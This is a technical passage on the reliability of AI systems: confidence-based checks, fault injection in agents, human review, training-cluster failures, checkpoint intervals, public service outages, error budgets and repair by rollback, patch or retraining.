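At 50% coverage, even a perfect fallback would only reduce delivered failures from 2.7% to 2.5%, because the check misses most of the failures that get delivered. Most flagged answers are false alarms, so the fallback's workload hardly depends on coverage. To reduce that workload, the operator has to make the check raise fewer false alarms.

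The calculation assumes that the fallback does no worse on flagged demands than on others, which is doubtful if the same inputs are hard for both systems. If the fallback failed on 30% of the demands that the model had got wrong, and still on 2% of the false alarms, delivered failures would rise from 0.8% to 2.0%. This problem is especially likely when the fallback is a second language model, because different models often make the same mistakes.

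### Using confidence as the check

The check that requires the fewest resources uses the model's own confidence. In selective prediction, the system answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the question on. Raising the threshold catches more failures but withholds more good answers. An operator can see the whole trade-off by plotting the error rate among answered questions against the share of questions answered.

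In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare this curve with an ideal one. A model that is right on 80% of questions could answer 80% of them without error if its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one. If it had to answer 90%, its best possible accuracy would be 0.8/0.9, or 89%. Real models do worse, partly because some questions are ambiguous and partly because the models rank their answers badly.

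Good calibration does not make up for bad ranking, as with the perfectly calibrated agent that states 70% confidence on every task. The usual corrections for overconfidence rescale the scores but leave their order almost unchanged. If a correction lowers one answer's score from 95% to 80% and another's from 90% to 70%, the first still ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that such corrections do little to improve selective prediction, and that closing the gap requires a score that can reorder the answers. Calibration is still useful for choosing the threshold, because an operator who wants answers that are at least 90% likely to be right needs to know which scores correspond to that probability.

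In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) measured how much language models gain from abstaining by giving 20 models 524 questions each. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it, which produced four levels of confidence. The table gives error rates for five of the models. The last column is calculated from the two before it, and random abstention would score 20% there.

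| Model | Error, answering 50% | Error, answering all | Error, answering 80% | Share of errors withheld at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 7.3% | 3.4% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.1% | 6.3% | 4.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.0% | 14.7% | 18.3% | about 0% |

With a perfect ranking, all five could have answered 80% of the questions without error. Sonnet 4.6 had the best ranking of the 20, but it would catch 63% of its failures and wrongly withhold about 17% of its good answers, well short of the check in the worked example. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers, and those were no more accurate than the ones it withdrew.

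DeepSeek-R1 tended to keep its wrong answers and withdraw its right ones. It kept 18% of its answers, of which only 25% were right, and withdrew the rest, of which 99% were right. Such a consistent reversal could mean that the model misunderstood the choice rather than misjudged its ability, but an operator who delivered only the answers it kept would have delivered mostly errors.

Four levels of confidence are coarse, so a finer scale might do better. Results also varied by subject. Sonnet 4.6's ranking was almost perfect on one group of questions and slightly worse than guessing on another. An operator should therefore draw the curve for its own mix of questions.

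Having a model check its own answers can help, but a simple probability score sometimes works better. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small Qwen model checked its own answers to science questions. When it answered 80% of the questions, its error rate was 27.1% with self-checking, compared with 36.9% using a score based on average token probabilities. On questions about common misconceptions, self-checking lowered the error rate from 44.4% with the same score to 39.5%, but another simple probability score lowered it to 37.5%.

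### Loud and quiet faults

Agents also have to notice when their tools fail. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested whether they do by using fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

Kraishan ran agents based on six models through 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and inserted at most one fault per run. Three kinds of fault were loud, meaning they produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, quiet kind, the tool returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

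Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with a loud fault and 58.8% of runs with a quiet one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs when the tool had worked correctly, so part of the 58.8% probably reflects a general tendency to report problems. If the check in the worked example caught 58.8% of failures and raised false alarms on 26.8% of correct results, 28% of demands would go to the fallback and 2.6% would still end in failure.

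Two remedies did not work. Telling models to check every result barely changed how often they detected quiet faults (59.6% with the instruction, 60.6% without), though Kraishan tried this on only one pair of Claude models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their plans after a fault 10.4 points more often, but were no more likely to complete the task as they would have without the fault.

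The detection figures are based on what agents wrote, so they count a fault as missed if an agent noticed it but did not mention it. The models are also no longer the newest. But *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap with other faults and mostly different models. The agents it tested passed 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly and just under half of those in which the tool returned bad data.

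An operator can catch some quiet faults with ordinary software. If a tool reports more fuel than the tank can hold, a range check will flag it every time. Kraishan recommends checking values as they reach the agent, because a dashboard that counts only error messages will miss the same faults that the agent misses.

### AgentChaos

AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), injects faults one layer lower, into the replies that an agent system receives from its language model. It intercepts the web traffic between them, so testers don't have to change the agent's code. IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, the tool's code repository, describes six types of fault:

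- **Crashes:** a server error or a timeout.
- **Omissions:** an empty reply, or one cut off after 30% of its length.
- **Wrong values:** garbled characters or the wrong format.

Each fault can affect either the text or the tool call in a reply. It can occur once, on every call, on the first three calls, or on each call with a probability of 0.3. That gives 48 combinations, and 17 further set-ups vary the position of a fault or combine several faults. The software checks that each fault occurred and leaves out tasks in which it didn't.

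AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* reports tests of five agent systems, four of them on programming, mathematics and general knowledge. The table shows how many percentage points each of those four lost on a set of programming problems, averaged over the faults.

| System | How it works | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Five agents in a fixed sequence | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
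| MAD | Debate between agents | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | Conversation between two agents | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | Agents that divide and revise the work | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

MapCoder did worst with every model, losing about twice as much as the others. Its agents work in series, so a damaged reply at one stage can spoil all the later ones. The project claims that the ranking of the systems is the same for all four models, but in its own figures EvoMAC lost the least of the four systems with Claude and the second most with each of the other models. The results support the narrower conclusion that a fixed sequence of agents is fragile whichever model it uses.

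Truncated replies caused larger losses than any other single type of fault. Systems usually detected server errors and timeouts and retried, but they could mistake a truncated reply for a complete one. Truncation was also diagnosed correctly afterwards only 4.3% of the time. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which tested automated diagnosis on 275 logs from five agent systems, likewise found low accuracy in identifying and locating injected faults.

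These averages do not predict losses in ordinary use, because they give a brief network glitch the same weight as a fault that occurs on every call. To predict losses, an engineer would have to weight each fault by how often it happens. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) moves toward this by basing its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 public code repositories. Because people report some kinds of incident more than others, it describes the result as a stress test rather than a certification.

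### Removing the damage

To recover from a fault, an agent has to both notice it and remove the wrong information from its memory. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Errors usually entered early, often as a wrong decision or an invented fact about the state of the task. In most runs, the log already contained evidence that would have justified stopping. Agents detected the problem in a third of the runs but never removed the wrong information.

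The sample contained only failures, so it leaves out any runs in which an agent detected and repaired an error. It therefore can't show how often recovery works, but it suggests which controls would have helped. Saving the agent's state at intervals would have rescued few of these runs, probably in part because a saved copy is useless if it already contains the error. Comparing the agent's beliefs with the real environment would have helped more often. For example, a refund agent could look up an order again just before paying instead of relying on its notes.

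Containment limits the harm an error can do before it is detected. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its permissions as if it were an untrusted program. The restrictions should be in separate software that the agent cannot override.

### Systems that may stop and systems that may not

The right fallback depends on whether the system can safely stop. A fail-safe system goes into a harmless state when it detects a failure. The refund agent can do this by holding a payment, which annoys the customer but loses no money. A fail-operational system, such as an aircraft's flight controls, has to keep working after a failure, at least for a while, because it cannot safely switch off during operation.

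A fail-operational system, which must keep running after a fault, needs more redundancy than a system that may stop. Comparing the answers of two computers can reveal a disagreement but not which computer is wrong. That is enough for a system that may stop, but a fail-operational system needs a third computer to outvote the faulty one, or a separate backup that is good enough to take over. Neither arrangement detects an error that all the computers share.

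A driverless car is somewhere in between. It doesn't have to finish the journey, but stopping immediately could leave it in the middle of a junction, so its fallback has to be able to drive it to a safe place. Even when stopping is safe for one car, it can be harmful if hundreds stop at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve.

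Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

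Asking for confirmation had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time too many cars needed the same fallback at once. Suppose 20 people can each answer one request a minute, for a total of 1,200 an hour, and the team normally receives 300 an hour. If a power cut raises the number to 2,400 an hour, the backlog grows by 1,200 an hour. A car that requests help at the end of the first hour has to wait an hour for an answer.

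Average figures don't show this risk. In the worked example, 14% of demands go to the fallback, so a shop with 1,000 requests a day might hire enough staff for 140. If a fault in the order database made the check flag every request, all 1,000 would reach the staff on the same day. The human fallback is a shared component, so overloading it is a common-cause failure that affects every waiting request.

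Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That may be difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo's main technical remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company also promised better emergency plans and updated training for first responders. Fewer requests will shorten the queue, but each request was also a check on the car's judgment. The change is therefore safe only if the cars make good enough decisions at these junctions on their own. If cars could find a safe place to wait without help, a backlog would do less harm, whatever caused it.

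### How well people catch errors

The worked example also assumes very accurate human review. Of the 1,400 flagged answers, 450 (about a third) are wrong. If staff only approve or correct these answers, and never spoil a good one, they must catch 94% of the errors to keep failures to 2% of flagged demands. If they caught 60%, 180 errors would get through, and delivered failures would be 2.3% instead of 0.8%.

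People probably do not reach 94% routinely. Kraishan cites 1990s research on automation bias, including work on pilots in highly automated cockpits. The research describes operators who accept wrong output because nothing about its presentation suggests a problem. Agents showed the same weakness with quiet faults. Reviewers may also stop reading when they receive too many requests, as Microsoft's testers found.

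This evidence shows how reviewers fail, but not how often they fail in a particular job. A company can measure that by planting known errors among the flagged answers and counting how many its staff catch. If they catch all of 30 planted errors, the 3/n bound implies that they could still miss up to about 10% of similar ones. The test should also include busy days, because reviewers with a minute per answer may do much better than those with ten seconds.

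### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise in the system or in its environment (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers will have to take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment and those that serve as safety components of products such as lifts.

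Providers may use redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan, to make a system robust, but the article does not require it. The article also sets no failure rate or minimum detection coverage, although providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's introductory explanation, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it encounters certain anomalies or leaves its predetermined boundaries. A provider whose system cannot safely stop would have to rely on a backup instead.

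Article 15 does not apply yet. Under the 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

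## Availability, repair and degraded service

A fallback keeps a service running until someone repairs the fault. The classical formulas for failure and repair work best for hardware, including the computers that train AI models.

### One failed chip stops the whole job

Companies train large models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that share the calculations between them. Usually training can continue only while every GPU works, so the GPUs form a series system and their hazards add up. For N identical GPUs with a constant hazard,

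MTTF of the job = MTTF of one GPU / N

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a model on 16,384 GPUs, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is one every 3.1 hours across the cluster, or one per GPU every 5.8 years. GPU problems caused 59% of the interruptions, so a single GPU would average about 86,000 hours between such problems. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives 80,000 to 100,000 hours as typical.

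*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures, from two larger jobs at Meta, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives figures from a small cluster of newer chips. The row for 32,000 GPUs is based on an assumption of eight GPUs per server.

| Cluster | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Years between interruptions, per GPU |
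|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| Meta, 2026 | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 |
| Meta, 2026 | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 |
| Small cluster, 2026 | 504 | 3.2 days | 4.5 |

The last row rests on only 17 failures, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.8 to 7.7 years.

Going from 32,000 to 100,000 GPUs should have cut the time between interruptions from 2.6 hours to about 50 minutes, according to the formula. Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes, which they call an estimate in one place and production data in another. The formula holds only if the larger system uses equally reliable parts in the same way. The larger cluster spans several buildings and needs more network equipment, which may be one reason for the gap.

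Repair also takes longer in a bigger cluster. Setting up the network connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, and a full restart at the larger size took up to 10 minutes. If recovery takes 10 of every 18 minutes, the job trains for 44% of the time, compared with 95% to 97% for the job with 32,000 GPUs.

Salpekar and colleagues divide the GPUs into groups, each of which trains its own copy of the model on different data and regularly shares its results with the others. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. This cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80%. They found no significant loss of quality in the trained model, but they tested this on only 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

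### How often to save a training run

After a failure, a training job restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and everything else the job needs to continue. More frequent checkpoints take more time away from training but leave less work to repeat after each failure.

Let C be the time needed to save a checkpoint, M the job's MTTF, and τ the training time between checkpoints. Saving costs a share C/τ of the training time. A failure is about equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so it destroys τ/2 of work on average, and this happens once every M. The total share lost is therefore

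L(τ) = C/τ + τ/(2M)

The loss is smallest where its derivative, −C/τ² + 1/(2M), equals zero, which gives

τ = √(2CM)

At this interval the two costs are equal and add up to √(2C/M).

If each save stops training for one minute, a job like Llama 3's, with an MTTF of 186 minutes, should save about every 19 minutes (√(2 × 1 × 186)). The table compares this job with one that fails every 18 minutes.

| Time to save | MTTF of 186 minutes | MTTF of 18 minutes |
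|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Save every 19 minutes, lose 10% | Save every 6 minutes, lose 33% |
| 10 seconds | Save every 8 minutes, lose 4% | Save every 2.4 minutes, lose 14% |

The checkpoint interval doesn't have to be exact, since doubling it from the optimum raises the loss by only a quarter. Faster saving helps much more, but *FFTrainer* explains that checkpoints of large models are too big to write within one training step, and that copying them interrupts the GPUs' calculations.

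The formula leaves out restart time, which adds a further R/M to the overhead if each restart takes time R. With a 10-minute restart and a failure every 18 minutes, this adds 56%, and saving checkpoints more often cannot reduce it. The formula is also less accurate at this scale, because it assumes that the time between failures is much longer than the time a checkpoint or restart takes.

### Chips that compute wrongly without stopping

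Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong numbers, a problem called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Heavy training workloads can also trigger defects that the manufacturer's tests did not detect.

In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Salpekar and colleagues find such servers by running the same training steps repeatedly, with every source of randomness switched off, and looking for results that differ.

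These counts include only corruption that someone noticed. A checkpoint also protects less against a silent fault, because any copy saved after the fault began may contain the damage. Suppose a silent fault occurs every ten days and engineers take a day to notice it. If they have to discard that day's work, the job loses 10% of its time. The Llama-like job lost the same share to saving checkpoints and repeating work, but its failures were about 80 times as frequent.

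An up-or-down record also misses slow chips. One slow GPU can delay thousands of others waiting for its results. *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average.

### How often public AI services fail

People who use a finished model depend on the provider's servers, software and network. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected the incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published up to August 2024. The table gives the results for four services. The share of time without an incident is calculated from the two columns before it, and the true share is higher if incidents overlapped.

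| Service | Mean time between incidents | Mean time to resolve | Time without an incident | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.0 days | 3.6 hours | 96.2% | 99.66% |
| Claude | 4.8 days | 3.2 hours | 97.3% | 99.84% |
| OpenAI API | 5.6 days | 2.6 hours | 98.1% | 99.82% |
| Anthropic API | 5.2 days | 2.8 hours | 97.8% | 99.92% |

An API lets other companies' software use a model. The last two columns differ because many incidents don't count as outages, and because the availability figures follow OpenAI's practice of counting each minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes. Counting partial outages in full would lower ChatGPT's availability to 99.36%.

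Incident durations also vary widely around the means. Half of ChatGPT's incidents ended within 1.3 hours, but about 6% of OpenAI's incidents lasted more than a day. Incidents were most common during working hours, so an average over the whole week understates a customer's chance of encountering one.

Diagnosis took 2.7 of the 3 hours officially recorded for a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024. Engineers started investigating at 17:56, identified the problem at 20:39, released a fix ten minutes later and confirmed it at 20:56. Users had started reporting problems at about 17:30, before the official timeline began.

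The newest registry, described by Wu (2026) in *AIDA*, covers January 2025 to October 2026. It lists 303 disruptions lasting 1 to 24 hours at Anthropic and 175 at OpenAI. Anthropic's lasted 2.8 hours on average and OpenAI's 5.1, so OpenAI had fewer disruptions but slightly more total hours of disruption (887 against 838). These averages exclude short incidents and are not comparable with Chu and colleagues'. Classifying failures by cause would be hard, since 95% of the status reports don't give one.

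Providers also publish their own uptime. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the figures for the 90 days before 4 September 2026 as 99.94% for OpenAI's APIs, 99.64% for ChatGPT, 99.5% for Claude's API and 99.4% for the Claude website. The Claude website's figure is equivalent to about 13 hours without service. Claude's API had been less reliable in the spring, when the Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put its uptime at 99.05%, or roughly 20 hours of downtime in 90 days.

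OpenAI (2026) warns that its figures average over all models, subscription levels and types of error, so an individual customer's experience may differ. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) shows how much the method of counting matters. At least one OpenAI product had an open incident during 30% of the hours in October 2026, but that figure counts a minor billing problem the same as a complete outage.

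Customers can keep a second provider as a backup. Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different providers, whereas Anthropic's own services usually failed on the same days. But on 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems within a few hours. Notebookcheck found no documented common cause, and customers usually can't tell whether two providers depend on the same cloud company.

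The end of an outage, like its beginning, can be unclear. *Service Health Engineering for Distributed Systems* (2026) separates the time to restore a service from the time during which customers feel the effects, which can last until a backlog clears. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that errors on its main products were back to normal, but that some scheduled tasks were still running more than two hours late and others had not run.

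### Anthropic's three faults

A service can also stay up while its answers get worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers over the previous weeks.

| Fault | Share of requests affected | Introduced | Fixed | Days before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
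| A wrong setting favoured unsuitable tokens, such as Thai characters in English answers | Not stated | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| A software fault could discard the likeliest next token | Not stated | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 9 to 18 |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic began investigating only late in the month. Detecting the first fault therefore took about three weeks, and repairing it took about another week. The fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms until 16 September.

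The first fault affected users unevenly, which the average share of misrouted requests does not show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

A rough calculation helps explain why detection was slow. If 5% of answers are normally bad and the wrong server doubles that to 10%, sending 0.8% of requests there raises the overall rate only to 5.04%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, Anthropic would need to grade about 4.7 million answers from before the change and as many from after it. At the peak, when 16% of requests went to the wrong server, about 12,500 from each period would be enough. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take only about 430 answers from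 each, but engineers would have to suspect the servers first.

Anthropic gives several other reasons. Its tests didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations. The three faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

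Similar problems returned in 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default level of reasoning on 4 March to make it faster, then reversed the change on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March, a second change introduced a bug that, according to Willison (2026), kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning and made it forgetful. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to write less, which made Claude worse at programming, and withdrew it four days later. At least one of the three problems was present on about 41 of 47 days. At first, neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the problems.

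Investigations can also miss a fault completely. After users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, was getting worse, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team had found smaller issues but no single large one. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), a developer's own account, describes a fault that had entered the software on 1 October 2025, a month before that report. The developer diagnosed it on 8 January 2026, 99 days after it was introduced, and a fix followed the next day.

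### Three states instead of two

The usual availability formula has only two states, up and down. A third state, degraded, covers the time when the service responds but fails more often than it normally does. The share of time in any state is the number of episodes per year, multiplied by their average length and divided by the length of the year. If A is the share of time in a state and e is the share of requests that fail in it, then

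Correct service = A_correct × (1 − e_correct) + A_degraded × (1 − e_degraded)

The down state adds nothing, because every request fails.

Suppose a chatbot is down for 8.76 hours a year, so its uptime is 99.9%. Twice a year, an update raises the share of requests it gets wrong from 1% to 10%, and the company takes 30 days each time to find and fix the problem.

| State | Share of the year | Requests that fail in this state | Contribution to all failures |
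|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 83.46% | 1% | 0.83% |
| Degraded | 16.44% | 10% | 1.64% |
| Down | 0.10% | 100% | 0.10% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **2.58%** |

The chatbot is up 99.9% of the time but in its correct state for only 83.5% of the year. It handles 97.4% of requests correctly, and degraded periods cause 16 times as many failures as outages do. Halving the length of every outage would raise the share of requests handled correctly by 0.05 percentage points, while finding and fixing each bad update in 15 days instead of 30 would raise it by 0.74 points.

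These figures are based on the assumptions that requests arrive evenly through the year and that a wrong answer is as bad as a missing one. Users may act on a wrong answer, so degraded service can do more harm than the table shows.

### Tolerances and error budgets

UK financial regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance, the most disruption they can accept, for each important service. Firms usually express it as a length of time without service. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, proposes that services that depend on AI should also have a tolerance for correctness.

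In one of Shelby's examples, a model that assesses loan applications becomes less accurate when the firm moves into a new group of customers. It still scores every application on time, so the problem would never breach a tolerance based on outages. Shelby says the firm should decide in advance how inaccurate the model may become, regularly check its decisions against cases with known results, and switch to a fallback when the model crosses that limit. A manual fallback will work only if there are enough trained staff who practise using it.

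The proposal leaves each firm to set its own limits. Shelby acknowledges that accuracy is harder to monitor when a firm rents its model from a provider that may change it without notice. The firm can still send the model a fixed set of test questions every day, but those questions would need to resemble the firm's real work, and it may take years to learn whether a loan decision was right.

An error budget is the amount of failure a service is allowed over a set period. If the target is 99.9% uptime over 30 days, the budget is 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or about 43 minutes of downtime. A team that has used up its budget can stop making risky changes until the service recovers.

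A budget can also be set for correctness. Suppose the chatbot receives a million requests in 30 days and its target is 98% correct, which allows 20,000 failures. Its normal 1% error rate will use 10,000 of them. If an update raises the error rate to 10%, it adds about 3,000 failures a day, so the company has just over three days to detect and fix the problem. These failures would not count against the uptime budget, even if they continued for a month.

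To track this budget, the company has to grade a sample of answers. If it graded 500 a day, it would normally see about 5 failures, but about 50 after the bad update, so it would notice within a day. The same sample would not reveal a fault like Anthropic's first one, which initially affected 0.8% of requests. Such a fault would also use little of the total budget, although a few users might get much worse service for weeks. The company could therefore set separate limits for groups of users or servers.

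### Rollback, patch and retraining

Repairing a pump usually means replacing the broken part. The operator of an AI service can go back to an earlier version (a rollback), change the software or instructions around the model (a patch), or retrain the model itself.

A rollback is usually the fastest repair, often taking minutes or hours once engineers know which change to reverse. Finding that change can take much longer. Anthropic, for example, took 34 days to restore Claude Code's reasoning. A rollback also removes whatever the change had improved, which in that case was speed. It doesn't help when performance has dropped because the world has changed, since the old version will be equally out of date.

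A patch can take a day or several weeks, depending on how many systems need it. The main risk is that it introduces or exposes another fault, as happened with Anthropic's third fault. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that some servers occasionally discarded the most likely token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been masking a second fault, in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. That fault came and went depending on the batch size and whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic eventually replaced the fast method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

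Retraining is the main remedy when a model no longer fits current conditions. A small fraud detector might need only a few hours of computing, but Meta's 54-day record for Llama 3 covered only part of that model's initial training. Collecting new examples with correct answers can add weeks. Retraining can also break a wider range of previously working behavior than other repairs can.

A rollback comes closest to the classical assumption that repair leaves a system as good as new, provided that the users, documents and tools haven't changed. After a patch or retraining, the operator needs to test the new version before considering the repair complete. Testing lengthens the repair, but skipping it risks another failure. If the old version still works, the operator can limit the harm by rolling back first and preparing the permanent repair while customers use the old version.
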